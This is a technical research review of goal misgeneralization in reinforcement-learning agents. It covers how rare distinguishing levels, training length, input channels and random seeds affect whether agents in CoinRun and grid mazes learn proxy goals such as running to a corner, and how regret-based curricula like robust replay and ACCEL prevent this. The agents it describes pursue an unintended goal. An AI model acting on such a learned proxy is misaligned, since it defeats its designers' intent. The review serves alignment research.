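In CoinRun, L is roughly 0.41 and α roughly 2%, so an agent that ignores the coins loses at most about 0.8% of the available reward. Yet Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in this share of levels greatly reduced the failure. If one reader's estimate of a threefold reduction is about right, training removed roughly two-thirds of a loss that was already below 1%.

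The agents probably did this without being close to perfect. In the original game, an agent that Cobbe and colleagues trained on 16,000 levels scored 98 out of 100 on those levels. If the later agents fell short by a similar amount, a policy that ignored coins but otherwise played perfectly would have been well within the slack, yet training still moved away from it. PPO has no rule for stopping when a policy comes within ε of the best. The slack describes where a training run ends up, but even a small difference in return can affect the updates during training.

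The same calculation gives almost the same loss in three other settings. The losses are estimates based on the games' published rules, expressed as a share of the reward for the object.

| Setting | Distinguishing share | Average loss in those levels | Average loss in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, 2% random coins | About 2% | 41% | 0.8% | Failure much less common |
| Cheese on a Dish, α = 1% | 1% | About 85% | 0.9% | Mice pursued the cheese |
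| Cheese in the Corner, α = 1% | 1% | About 82% | 0.8% | Mice still headed for the corner |
| Maze, 5×5 cheese region | About 96% | Up to 0.8% | Up to 0.8% | Mouse often ignored distant cheese |

The Maze figure is an upper limit, and the real loss may be close to zero. But the other three settings have nearly equal losses and still produce different results, so the amount of reward lost cannot fully explain the differences.

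Differences in slack do not explain much either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the same algorithm, number of steps and discount factor for both cheese games, and almost the same network. If slack set the threshold, the slack would have to be between about 2.5% and 8% of the reward in Cheese in the Corner, but between 0.3% and 0.9% in Cheese on a Dish. Something about each game must make the same loss easier or harder to correct through training.

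### How many levels, and how often

A given percentage of levels can mean very different numbers of examples. At a rate of 2%, a CoinRun agent replays about 2,000 levels with random coins. If an agent in the grid games gets new levels for every batch, it sees about 15,600 different distinguishing levels in 200 million steps at α = 1%, but only about 16 at α = 0.001%.

At the lowest share, a distinguishing level turns up about once in 390 batches of 256 levels. The algorithm makes five passes over each batch, with four updates to the network per pass, so about 7,800 updates separate one distinguishing level from the next. These updates do not favour the corner over the cheese, because both goals earn the same reward on the other levels, but they may still overwrite what the network learned from the last distinguishing level.

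At a rate of 1%, an average batch contains two or three distinguishing levels. If each of the four listed workers ran 64 copies of the game, the CoinRun agents also played 256 copies at once, so at a rate of 2% about five would have had a random coin at any time. That is only twice as many as in the mazes, which had far more variety.

An agent may need fewer levels to learn a goal than to learn a skill. Cobbe and colleagues saw substantial overfitting in CoinRun when they trained their simpler network on fewer than 4,000 levels. But the 2,000 levels with random coins only had to teach an agent that the coin mattered, since it could learn to jump over saws from the other 98,000. The same reasoning applies to the mazes, however, so it does not explain why the mice needed more.

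### Levels and time steps

PPO learns from time steps, and a level in which the agent misses the object can last much longer than one in which it succeeds. In the original CoinRun, each new episode starts in a randomly chosen level. If a share m of episodes run to a limit of T steps and the rest last an average of S steps, the long episodes make up this share of all steps:

mT / (mT + (1 − m)S)

In the CoinRun example, m is 0.0082. If an ordinary episode lasts 100 steps and an episode with a missed coin always lasts 1,000, the missed episodes make up about 8% of the agent's experience, roughly ten times their share of episodes. Cobbe and colleagues give a range of 50 to 500 steps for an optimal agent. The missed episodes' share of experience is 14% if ordinary episodes last 50 steps and 1.6% if they last 500.

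The 1,000-step limit is from the original game. Langosco and colleagues do not give a limit for their modified version, and if it were 500, the share would be about 4%. Some misses are also deaths, which end the episode early. The share falls as the agent improves, because it runs past fewer coins, so the extra weight on random-coin levels is greatest while the agent still has the wrong goal.

Episodes in Cheese in the Corner last at most 128 steps. A mouse that goes to the corner gets there in about 12 steps on average, so a miss lasts roughly ten times as long as a success. But each level appears to get 128 steps of play per batch, whether the mouse fails once or succeeds about ten times, assuming that a finished episode restarts in the same level. If so, distinguishing levels that make up 1% of all levels also make up 1% of the steps.

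Measured in steps, a 2% rate of random coins in CoinRun might therefore be closer to the 10% threshold in Cheese in the Corner than to the 1% rate that failed there. This hypothesis is untested, and there are reasons to doubt it. An agent that keeps jumping against a wall learns little from most of those steps, because once the critic predicts no reward there, its prediction is correct. The hypothesis also cannot explain the threshold of about 1% in Cheese on a Dish, where each level gets the same 128 steps. Touching the dish ends the episode in that game, so failed attempts are short and the mouse may make many of them in one level.

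What the agent can see probably does not favour CoinRun either. A mouse sees from the start that the cheese is not in the corner, so its critic can learn to predict less reward if the mouse usually misses such cheese. A CoinRun agent without memory cannot tell that it has passed a coin once the coin is out of view. It finds out only at the end of the level, which should make it harder to connect the lost reward with the decision to run past the coin.

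### Goals that are easier to learn

Inductive bias could explain why the same incentive is enough to change what agents learn in one game but not in another. The simpler proxies that Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn may depend on features that the network and training algorithm favour. Other proxies are denser, meaning the agent achieves them more often and so has more successes to learn from.

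The researchers compare this with evolution, which selects for reproduction but produced humans who care more about things like food and love than about how many descendants they have. They also cite Singh and colleagues (2010), who noted that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy reward. A proxy can therefore help an agent learn, even if it later misdirects the agent.

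The density explanation fits Keys and Chests best. The agent has to pick up a key before it can open a chest, so it collects keys earlier and at least as often as it opens chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest this is one reason their agent learned to gather keys. Density cannot explain the corner habit, because when the cheese is in the corner, the mouse reaches both at the same moment. The explanation there would have to be that the proxy is simpler, perhaps because the corner is always in the same place and the mouse can find it without looking for the cheese.

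### Simplicity against lost reward

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) combines simplicity and lost reward in one formula. The paper studies an idealized learner that keeps a probability distribution over all settings of a network's weights and updates it with experience. It measures a policy's performance by its regret, G, which is the best possible average return minus the policy's own, and its complexity by the local learning coefficient, λ. Roughly, halving the permitted extra loss around a policy shrinks the volume of weight settings that qualify by a factor of 2^λ. A simple policy has a low λ, so relatively many nearby settings perform almost as well.

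After n episodes, the learner favours the region of weight settings with the lowest value of nG + λ log n. The first term grows faster than the second, so lost reward matters more and more compared with complexity. Suppose a proxy-seeking policy is simpler than the intended one by δλ but has a regret that is higher by δG. The learner prefers the proxy until it reaches a critical number of episodes, n*, given by

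n* / log n* = δλ / δG

If the proxy policy loses an average of L in distinguishing levels and nothing in other levels, then δG = αL. The table shows the result for L = 0.4 and an invented complexity difference of 20.

| Distinguishing share | Critical number of episodes | Distinguishing episodes among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25,000 | 510 |
| 1% | 55,000 | 550 |
| 0.2% | 317,000 | 630 |

Cutting the share of distinguishing episodes to a tenth multiplies the necessary training by about 12, but the number of those episodes rises by only a quarter. On this theory, their number matters much more than their share, and a threshold in α appears because training stops after a fixed number of steps. With enough training, any share above zero would work. Two games with the same lost reward could have different thresholds if the intended goal adds more complexity in one than in the other.

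The numbers in the table are illustrations, not predictions for CoinRun or the mazes. Nobody has reported δλ for those agents, and the result also depends on how strongly the idealized learner weighs a unit of lost reward. The formula requires both policies to be local minima of regret, meaning that no small change to a policy's weights improves it. An agent that ignores coins may not meet this condition, since a slight tendency to turn towards them could raise its return.

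Elliott and colleagues tested the general idea in a simplified Cheese in the Corner. The mouse moves on an 11×11 grid without inner walls. The cheese is placed at random in a share α of episodes and in the top left corner in the rest. There are only 14,520 possible states, so the researchers could calculate regret exactly. They used much the same network design as Abdel Sadek and colleagues, but trained it with REINFORCE, which is simpler than PPO and has no critic.

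In the illustrated run, the mouse learned in stages. At first it moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Then it took definite routes towards the top left, passing through the cheese when possible. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. Regret fell abruptly between the stages while the estimated complexity rose, as the theory predicts. For the earliest stage, the estimate of λ was 28.4 ± 5.7 across 25 random seeds.

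This supports the idea that agents can learn a simple proxy before a more complex goal. It doesn't show the effect of a rare level, because α was about two-thirds in that run, well above the thresholds in the other mazes. Elliott and colleagues also describe the relationship between their idealized learner and real training as an open problem.

### Which explanations experiments have tested

In the most direct test, which concerns inductive bias, Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed how many input channels marked the dish but kept the game's rules the same. With more channels, domain randomization needed more distinguishing levels to prevent the failure. The reward at stake and the number of levels did not change, so the difference must come from how readily the network learned each goal.

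Training agents for longer in Cheese on a Dish helped at α = 0.1% but did much less at lower shares. Longer training both gives an agent more distinguishing levels and reduces the slack, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two helped. In CoinRun, researchers could cut the training set from 100,000 levels to 10,000 while keeping the rate of random coins at 2% and the number of steps at 200 million. If 200 random-coin levels worked as well as 2,000, the number of different examples would matter little.

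None of these experiments tested density separately from simplicity, or the share of time steps separately from the share of levels. A simple test for time steps would be to end each CoinRun episode as soon as the agent touches the end wall, so that a missed coin takes up no more time than a collected one. If randomizing the coin in 2% of levels then reduced the failure less than before, the long episodes after a miss were probably part of the reason so few levels were enough.

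## How training length, random seed and visual cues move the threshold

The grid-maze thresholds of about 10% and 1% come from one length of training, one way of showing the maze to the network, and three to eight agents per setting. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried longer training, smaller cheese regions and different numbers of channels for the dish. In Cheese on a Dish, longer training lowered the threshold roughly tenfold, and the threshold depended on how prominently the dish appeared in the input. Most of the evidence on random seeds comes from other studies.

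### Training for longer

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended training of the domain-randomization agents in Cheese on a Dish from the usual 200 million steps to 1,500 million, testing them every 100 million steps. They kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, constant throughout.

When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, the agents still went to the dish at 200 million steps but gradually stopped with more training. At lower shares, extra training brought diminishing returns. The researchers call the overall gain slight, but if "stops misgeneralizing" means the same at both training lengths, 7.5 times as much training lowered the threshold from about 1% to about 0.1%.

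The number of distinguishing levels may explain why the lower shares improved so little. The counts below again assume that each of the 256 copies of the game gets a new level for every batch.

| Distinguishing share | Training steps | Distinguishing levels played | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 million | 15,600 | Mice pursued the cheese |
| 0.1% | 200 million | 1,560 | Mice still went to the dish |
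| 0.1% | 1,500 million | 11,700 | Failure gradually disappeared |
| 0.01% | 1,500 million | 1,170 | Little further improvement |

After 1,500 million steps at 0.01%, an agent had played fewer distinguishing levels than one trained at 0.1% for the normal time, and that was too few. The results are therefore compatible with agents needing between 1,560 and 11,700 distinguishing levels, whatever share of training those levels make up. If so, agents at 0.01% would need up to 15,000 million steps, or about 50 hours on one A100. But the distinguishing levels would also be ten times farther apart than at 0.1%, and the network might forget more between them.

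Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not extend training in the other two games. Agents in Keys and Chests already trained for 400 million steps and still had a threshold of about 10%, but without a shorter run to compare, it is hard to tell whether the extra time helped. In Cheese in the Corner, a run of 1,500 million steps at α = 1% would contain about 117,000 distinguishing levels, close to the 156,000 that agents got at 10% in the normal time. If agents in the longer run still headed for the corner, the share of distinguishing levels would probably matter separately from their number.

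### Smaller regions in a few of the levels

The corner-region experiment in the grid mazes tests something different from the Procgen Maze sweep. In the Procgen sweep, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese inside the region in every training level, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues did so in only a share α of the grid-maze levels and left the cheese in the corner square in the rest.

The description of the experiment does not give α, but α was presumably below the usual threshold of about 10%, because domain randomization scored poorly even with the largest region, where the setup is identical to that of the main experiment.

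This does not contradict the improvement with region size in Procgen Maze, because a wide region can't help much if the cheese is rarely placed outside the corner. Neither experiment shows how region size trades off against the share of levels that use the region. To find out, researchers would have to vary both, for example by comparing a 5×5 region in every level with a 13×13 region in 10% of them.

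### How many channels show the dish

The dish differs from the cheese only in its six input channels, which the researchers added to get a clearer case of the failure. They then varied the number of dish channels and trained new agents for 200 million steps.

With one dish channel, agents trained with domain randomization were "somewhat robust" even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding channels made them significantly more prone to pursue the dish. The 1% threshold therefore applies to the six-channel version and would probably be lower with fewer channels.

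Copies of the same information likely matter because they let the network learn to use it faster. The first layer multiplies each channel by separate weights and adds the results, so six identical channels act like one channel whose weight is the sum of six. At the start of training, when the weights are random, this sum is typically about 2.4 times as large as a single weight (√6). Adam, the update rule these agents used, moves each weight by a similar amount whatever the size of its error signal, so the sum can also change about six times as fast. The network can therefore learn to respond to the dish before it has learned much about the cheese.

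The good result with one channel may overstate what agents learned from the rare distinguishing levels. If training includes no distinguishing levels and each object has one channel, nothing favours either object. A mouse that goes to whichever object is nearer would get the cheese in about half of distinguishing levels, and a group of agents in which half pursue each object would average about the same. An average score near one half could therefore look like partial robustness even if the agents had learned nothing from the rare levels, so it should be compared with the score of agents trained with 0% distinguishing levels.

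The experiment also makes the difference between the two cheese games harder to explain. Mice stopped pursuing the dish at 1% of levels, even though it had a sixfold advantage in the input. They kept going to the corner, which had no channel of its own, until the share reached about 10%. Removing the dish's advantage would widen the gap between the games.

### Which cue a retrained agent follows

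Agents trained identically except for the random seed can learn different goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed this in a simplified version of the colour-and-shape experiment from which Cheese on a Dish derives, training over 1,000 agents and testing them in over 10 million episodes. They report that the agent in the original experiment trained on a yellow line and then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report the shapes the other way round, but in both accounts the agent followed the colour.

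The original result arose partly because the agent sometimes couldn't see the objects it was choosing between. The game shrinks each image before the network receives it, and in a sample of 100 levels this erased the red line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the problem by using objects in pure colours and 5×5 mazes without dead ends. This also cut a training run from about 40 GPU hours to 40 minutes.

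In one experiment, researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Each agent then played 1,000 new levels containing two objects. When the objects were a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, while several had no preference but still moved competently. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

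Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace much of this to the way computers store colour. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and a yellow object appears in both red and green, so an agent can find the yellow line equally well through either. An agent that relies on the red channel will respond to a yellow gem but not to a green line, while one that relies on the green channel can detect both. The researchers trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, and many had no strong preference.

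The colour channels explain only part of the agents' preferences. An agent's choice between the red and green lines explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the red line and the yellow gem. Another 100 agents were trained on a red line, which appears in only one channel, so they should all have followed that colour. When they had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly, and the researchers could not explain why. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

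Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite bias. They trained agents in 8×8 mazes to reach objects such as a red cross, and shape generally influenced the agents' later choices more than colour did. They used one seed per agent, but the pattern held across many combinations of colours and shapes. Which cue is easier evidently depends on the objects and how the game draws them, so a threshold measured with one set of images may not hold for another.

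### Thresholds from a few agents

The colour-and-shape study is only indirect evidence about thresholds, because no training level made colour and shape lead to different objects. The reward therefore favoured neither cue, and an agent trained from any seed could learn either one. Levels that distinguish the cues push all agents towards the intended goal, so the seed should matter less well above the threshold. Near the threshold, the push is just strong enough to work for some agents, and differences between seeds could be largest.

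Suppose each agent ends up with either the intended goal or the proxy, and half of the agents trained at some share get the intended one. With three agents, there is a 25% chance that all of them end up with the same goal, which would make the outcome look settled. Even a group in which every agent succeeds leaves considerable doubt about how often training fails:

| Agents trained | Chance that all agree when the true split is even | Highest failure rate still plausible if all succeed (95% limit) |
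|---|---|---|
| 3, as in Cheese on a Dish | 25% | 63% |
| 5, as in Keys and Chests | 6% | 45% |
| 8, as in Cheese in the Corner | 0.8% | 31% |
| 80 | Practically zero | 4% |

The trend across neighbouring shares adds some assurance, since luck is unlikely to produce a steady improvement over several of them. But it does little to rule out occasional failures. If one agent in 500 learned a very different goal, only about 1.6% of groups of eight would include such an agent.

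### Comparable shares in language models

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how the distinguishing share affects goals outside grid mazes, either in other games or in agents built on language models. The nearest comparison is *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), which studies small language models learning grammar. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 80 models for each mixture of data, so their results show the differences between seeds much more clearly.

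The models had to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, while a simpler rule moves the first one. Both rules work for every question in the training data. They differ on sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary, "doesn't", belongs to the clause about singing. The training data also included statements that the model only had to copy. Some of these had a clause in the middle, and such statements encourage the correct rule. The researchers varied their share.

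At 10%, average accuracy on the sentences that distinguish the rules jumped from near 0% to 80%. But individual models scored either about 0% or between 80% and 100%, depending on the seed. Some models trained above this average threshold still learned the simpler rule, even when all the copied sentences supported the correct one.

As far as anyone knows, the match with the mazes' 10% is a coincidence. No training question penalized the simpler rule, whereas a maze that distinguishes the two goals withholds the reward from a mouse pursuing the wrong one. The percentages also measure different things. In the related experiments in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), half of the 100,000 training examples were copied statements, so 10% of those statements would be only 5% of all examples.

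Qin and colleagues also tested models every 2,000 updates. Some kept switching between high and low accuracy on the sentences that separate the two rules, even though their accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed stable. The models that stabilized had adopted one rule or the other almost completely. If maze agents near the threshold fluctuate in the same way, the result of a single test at the end of training could depend on when training stopped. The longer runs in Cheese on a Dish included repeated tests, but these were 100 million steps apart and could have missed such swings.

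### Settings that experiments have not varied

No published sweep seems to have changed the network's size or the training algorithm near a threshold. Shah and colleagues replaced the usual PPO and memoryless network, but they moved the coin in most levels. The grid-maze group also kept the discount factor and the bonus for trying varied actions fixed within each game. That bonus was ten times as large in Keys and Chests as in the cheese games, which is another reason not to attribute differences between the thresholds to the games alone.

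Network size might matter a lot. Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of language models and retrained them on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, only some of the models with 0.5 billion parameters learned to answer in the required format, while all of those with 1.5 billion did. However, the larger models made five passes over the data and the smaller ones only two, so size may not fully explain the difference. Answering in the right format is also a skill, and a larger network that learns skills from fewer examples might also learn a proxy goal faster.

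It is also unclear whether the order of training moves the threshold. These sweeps included distinguishing levels from the start, but a developer who discovers the wrong goal late would have to add them afterwards. Brown and Young trained agents to pursue one object and then another, and found that preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. A late correction might therefore need a larger share of distinguishing levels. The effect may be modest, since a model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well as one that included it.

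Many of these tests would need little compute in the grid mazes. At 40 minutes a run, training 80 agents at a single share would take about 53 GPU hours, roughly a quarter of what Abdel Sadek and colleagues used for the corner-region experiment.

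## Training methods that find and repeat the rare levels

Domain randomization shows the agent distinguishing levels at the same low rate whether it fails them or has mastered them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that estimate how much reward the agent misses in each level and repeat those where it misses the most. With the best of these methods, agents avoided the proxy goal in all three grid games, even when only one in 100,000 generated levels was distinguishing.

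### Choosing levels by regret

These methods rank levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. Suppose a mouse has learned to go to the top left corner. In one maze, the cheese is in that corner, 12 steps away. The mouse takes the shortest path and gets the best possible return, about 0.99, so its regret is zero. In another maze, the cheese is 20 steps away in the opposite direction. The best possible return is about 0.98 (0.999¹⁹), but the mouse gets nothing, so its regret is 0.98. A program that stores high-regret levels will drop the first maze and keep the second. The mouse then trains on the second maze repeatedly until it learns to get the cheese. Its regret there then falls, and other levels take priority.

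Choosing the levels with the lowest return would not have the same effect, because it would favor impossible levels. When walls cut off the cheese, every policy gets zero return, the lowest possible, and so has zero regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in Cheese in the Corner. At most values of α, about 80% of the stored levels were impossible, and the agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

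Regret-based selection comes from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). In unsupervised environment design, a program adapts the training levels to the agent's current performance. The paper argues that minimizing the worst regret produces a successful policy if some policy can succeed wherever success is possible and the gap between success and failure is large enough. Cheese in the Corner meets both conditions. A mouse that reaches the cheese within the 128-step limit gets at least 0.88, so its regret is at most 0.12. A mouse that misses reachable cheese has a regret of at least 0.88.

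### Replaying stored levels

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, introduced robust prioritized level replay. The program keeps a store of levels, called a buffer, which held 4,096 levels in the grid-maze experiments. It works as follows:

1. **Sample.** The program draws 256 new levels from the underlying distribution, in which a share α is distinguishing.
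2. **Estimate regret.** The agent plays these levels, and the program estimates its regret in each. The network does not change.
3. **Keep.** The program adds the levels with the highest estimates to the buffer, replacing levels with lower ones.
4. **Train.** In about a third of cycles, the program draws levels from the buffer instead of sampling new ones. The agent plays them, PPO updates the network, and the program revises the regret estimates.

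Regret estimates go out of date as the agent changes. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the probability of replaying a level as (1 − ρ)P_S + ρP_C, where P_S favours levels with high estimated regret and P_C favours levels with old estimates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set ρ to 0.1, which gives the age of the estimates a tenth of the weight.

Jiang and colleagues found that results improved when the agent trained only on replayed levels, not on newly sampled ones. Their theory suggests why. If the agent trains on replayed levels with probability p and on random levels otherwise, its worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the minimum by up to 2(1 − p) times the range of possible returns. If returns are between 0 and 1 and p is a third, this bound is about 1.3, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1. Training only on replayed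 levels sets p to 1 and removes the extra regret.

The table uses the published settings to estimate how many distinguishing levels each method would encounter in 200 million training steps. Robust replay samples about two batches for every batch it trains on, so it examines about twice as many new levels as domain randomization.

| α | Distinguishing levels played under domain randomization | Distinguishing levels sampled by robust replay | Largest share of the buffer they could fill |
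|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15,600 | 31,000 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1,560 | 3,100 | 76% |
| 0.01% | 156 | 310 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 16 | 31 | 0.8% |

Replay matters more than the doubled sample. Under domain randomization, the agent normally plays a distinguishing level in one batch and never again. Robust replay can return to the same level many times while the agent's regret there stays high. But it can only repeat levels it has already sampled, and at α = 0.001% it has found just 31 distinguishing levels by the end of training.

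### Editing stored levels

ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels) adds a way to make more of these levels. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced it to train more capable agents. After the agent trains on a batch of levels from the buffer, the program makes small random changes to them. The agent plays the edited copies without learning from them, and the program adds those with high estimated regret to the buffer.

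The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret. This is plausible for a mouse that heads for the corner, because if it misses the cheese in one maze, it will probably still miss it after the program moves a few walls. Editing a single distinguishing level can therefore produce many more. Some edits will block the route to the cheese, but those copies have zero regret, so an accurate regret estimate keeps them out of the buffer.

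In their main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 12 small edits to each level. An edit could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting square, but not move the cheese. In Keys and Chests, edits could move keys and chests but not change how many there were. ACCEL could therefore copy distinguishing levels it had already found, but not turn other levels into distinguishing ones.

### Two ways to estimate regret

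The program knows what return the agent gets, but it also needs the best return possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two estimators:

- **Max-latest** takes the highest return that the agent has ever achieved in the level and subtracts its current average return.
- **Oracle-latest** calculates the best possible return exactly and subtracts the current average.

In the cheese games, the exact calculation only requires the shortest path to the cheese. If that path has d steps, the best return is γ^(d−1). The calculation is harder in Keys and Chests because the order of collection matters, so the program checks 21,600 possible sequences of three keys and three chests and takes the best.

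Max-latest needs no solver, so researchers can use it in games where they do not know the best policy. But the estimate cannot rise until the agent has succeeded at least once. If a mouse has never reached the cheese in a maze, its best return and average return are both zero, so the estimated regret is zero even though the true regret may be 0.98. An accidental success raises the best return to nearly 1 while the average stays low, so the estimate rises and the program can select the level for repetition.

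Oracle-latest avoids this problem, but it requires solving every level exactly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues present it as a stand-in for better estimators than those now available. Its results show what level selection could achieve if regret were measured accurately. A developer working in a complicated environment could expect results closer to those of max-latest.

### What minimax regret guarantees

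Theorem 1 showed that a policy can pursue the proxy goal and still have a nearly optimal average return in training. Theorem 2 replaces the average with the worst case. Define a policy's worst-case regret as its highest average regret over any distribution of levels in the level space. Suppose the worst-case regret of a policy π is within ε of the lowest that any policy can achieve. Then, for every distribution of test levels in that space,

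V(π) ≥ V* − ε

where V and V* are the policy's average return and the best possible one, as in Theorem 1.

An adversary that tries to maximize regret could choose the test distribution, so π's regret in the test cannot exceed its worst-case regret. If the agent sees the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level and has a worst-case regret of zero. The worst-case regret of π is therefore at most ε, and so is its loss in the test.

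The distinguishing share does not appear in this result. Theorem 2's condition is much stronger than Theorem 1's. With an ε of 0.01, a policy can meet Theorem 1's condition and still fail completely in 1% of training levels, but to meet Theorem 2's it can lose at most 0.01 on average in any level, however rare that level is in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of optimal under every distribution must meet Theorem 2's condition. That condition is therefore the right target for training, but a policy that meets it is hard to find.

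Robust replay and ACCEL do not guarantee such a policy, because their theoretical support assumes that training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the level selector can do better by changing its strategy alone. Training may never reach one, because each keeps changing in response to the other. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes this as a source of instability beyond the changes that any learning agent causes in its own experience. In theory, the level selector can be imperfect, since the guarantee weakens only in proportion to how far the selector falls short of the highest regret. But if it never finds any distinguishing levels, it can fall short by almost the full return.

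The guarantee is also weaker when the agent cannot see the whole level, as in CoinRun. If two levels look the same at a fork but have the coin on different branches, no policy can take the best route in both, so some regret is unavoidable. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show that an adversary may keep choosing levels where regret cannot fall further, so the agent stops improving on other levels where it still could. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, lets the agent keep improving in such cases. The grid mazes don't have this problem because the mouse always sees the whole level.

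### Results in the grid mazes

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method prevented the failure when 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing, while domain randomization needed about 10%. Some regret-based methods also worked at lower percentages, and ACCEL with exact regret did so in all three games at every positive α tested, down to 0.001%. Robust replay with max-latest was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall.

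Abdel Sadek and colleagues also recorded which levels the program selected for training. In nearly every case, distinguishing levels made up a larger share of the selected levels than of the underlying distribution. This supports the explanation that the agents did better because they trained on more of these levels. As α fell, so did the share of distinguishing levels among those selected, and with most methods the agents eventually pursued the proxy goal again.

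These results show that regret-based methods need a smaller share of distinguishing levels in the underlying distribution, but not that agents learn the intended goal from fewer such levels in training. An agent at α = 0.1% might spend a tenth or more of its training on them. Under domain randomization the two shares are the same, so its threshold also measures the share seen in training, which the threshold for regret-based methods does not.

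The researchers repeated two of the earlier variations with regret-based methods. Adding input channels for the dish hardly affected the results, and the program selected distinguishing levels at about the same rate regardless of the number of channels. When the displaced cheese could appear only in a region near the corner, the program selected distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the underlying distribution, which prevented the failure in some cases.

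All methods used the same number of steps to update the network, but the regret-based methods also required playing new or edited levels to evaluate them. This extra play roughly doubled the computing time. A run took about 80 minutes in either cheese game and 110 minutes in Keys and Chests.

Extra computing time probably does not explain the regret-based methods' advantage, at least in Cheese on a Dish. At the lower shares, domain-randomization agents did worse even after 1,500 million steps, or about five hours, than most regret-based methods did within 200 million steps.

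### When the estimate misleads

ACCEL with max-latest failed in Keys and Chests, where plain domain randomization did better. Chests are scarce in this game's distinguishing levels, so the mouse is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance. The best return on record is then far below the best possible, so max-latest underestimates the mouse's regret.

An invented example, which ignores discounting, shows how this can reverse the ranking. In a distinguishing level, the mouse has never opened more than one of the three chests and now averages one, so its estimated regret is 0 but its true regret is 2. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, it has once opened three chests and now averages 2.5, so its estimated and true regret are both 0.5. The program therefore keeps the second level, even though the mouse has little left to learn there.

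With the max-latest estimate, the program did not select distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the underlying distribution. ACCEL's edits seem to have made this worse, because they produce more levels like those the estimate ranks highly. ACCEL succeeded in the same game when it used exact regret, so the estimate was the main problem.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) had already reported in *No Regrets* that common approximations of regret tracked the agent's success rate instead, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had mastered. The paper proposed selecting levels by learnability. For games with only success or failure, *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) defines learnability as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also selects levels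 by learnability.

Learnability may be a poor way to detect a proxy goal. If a mouse reaches the cheese in only 5% of attempts after it has been moved, its regret is about 0.95, but the level's learnability is only 0.0475. A level the mouse solves half the time has a learnability of 0.25, so it takes priority over that one. A level it never solves scores zero, the same as one it has mastered. Learnability could still help once an agent starts to solve the distinguishing levels, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied it in connection with goal misgeneralization.

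Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) propose a new regret estimator, Maximised Negative Advantage, in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They report that it identifies challenging levels better than existing estimators. They also combine it with a new level generator, and the combined method's advantage grows with the size of the environment. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an argument that regret estimates become noisy when rewards are sparse, as rewards are in all the games discussed here. Neither paper appears to have tested whether agents learn a proxy goal, so it is unknown whether a better estimator would fix the failure in Keys and Chests.

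### Starting with no distinguishing levels

In the main experiments, neither robust replay nor ACCEL could help at α = 0, because there were no distinguishing levels to find or copy. In a further experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits create them. ACCEL made 11 of its usual edits, then one that could change the type of level. In the cheese games, this last edit moved the cheese to a random square. In Keys and Chests, it made either keys or chests scarce, with equal probability.

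This version filled the buffer with distinguishing levels and prevented the failure even at α = 0, with either estimator. However, α describes only the levels sampled from the generators. In the cheese games, the last edit nearly always produces a distinguishing level, so the agent had ample access to them. An editor can therefore supply levels missing from the original distribution, but the result does not show that an agent can learn the intended goal without such levels.

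Two versions of ACCEL with more restricted edits help explain why it usually outperforms replay alone. In one, the last edit made each level distinguishing with probability α and non-distinguishing otherwise, so most copies of a rare distinguishing level lost the feature that made it useful. Agents trained this way did worse than those trained with the standard edits. In the other, about 35% of edited levels kept their type, and the results fell in between. ACCEL's advantage therefore seems to depend on its ability to copy distinguishing levels.

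### What the methods need from the designer

All of these methods need a simulator, generator or editor that can produce distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that more capable AI systems might become better at finding or constructing such levels, but they did not test this. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, designers cannot use regret to detect a wrong goal and need another source of information. The agent could ask an expert when it is in an unfamiliar situation. A person could also choose between possible goals, as in ACE.

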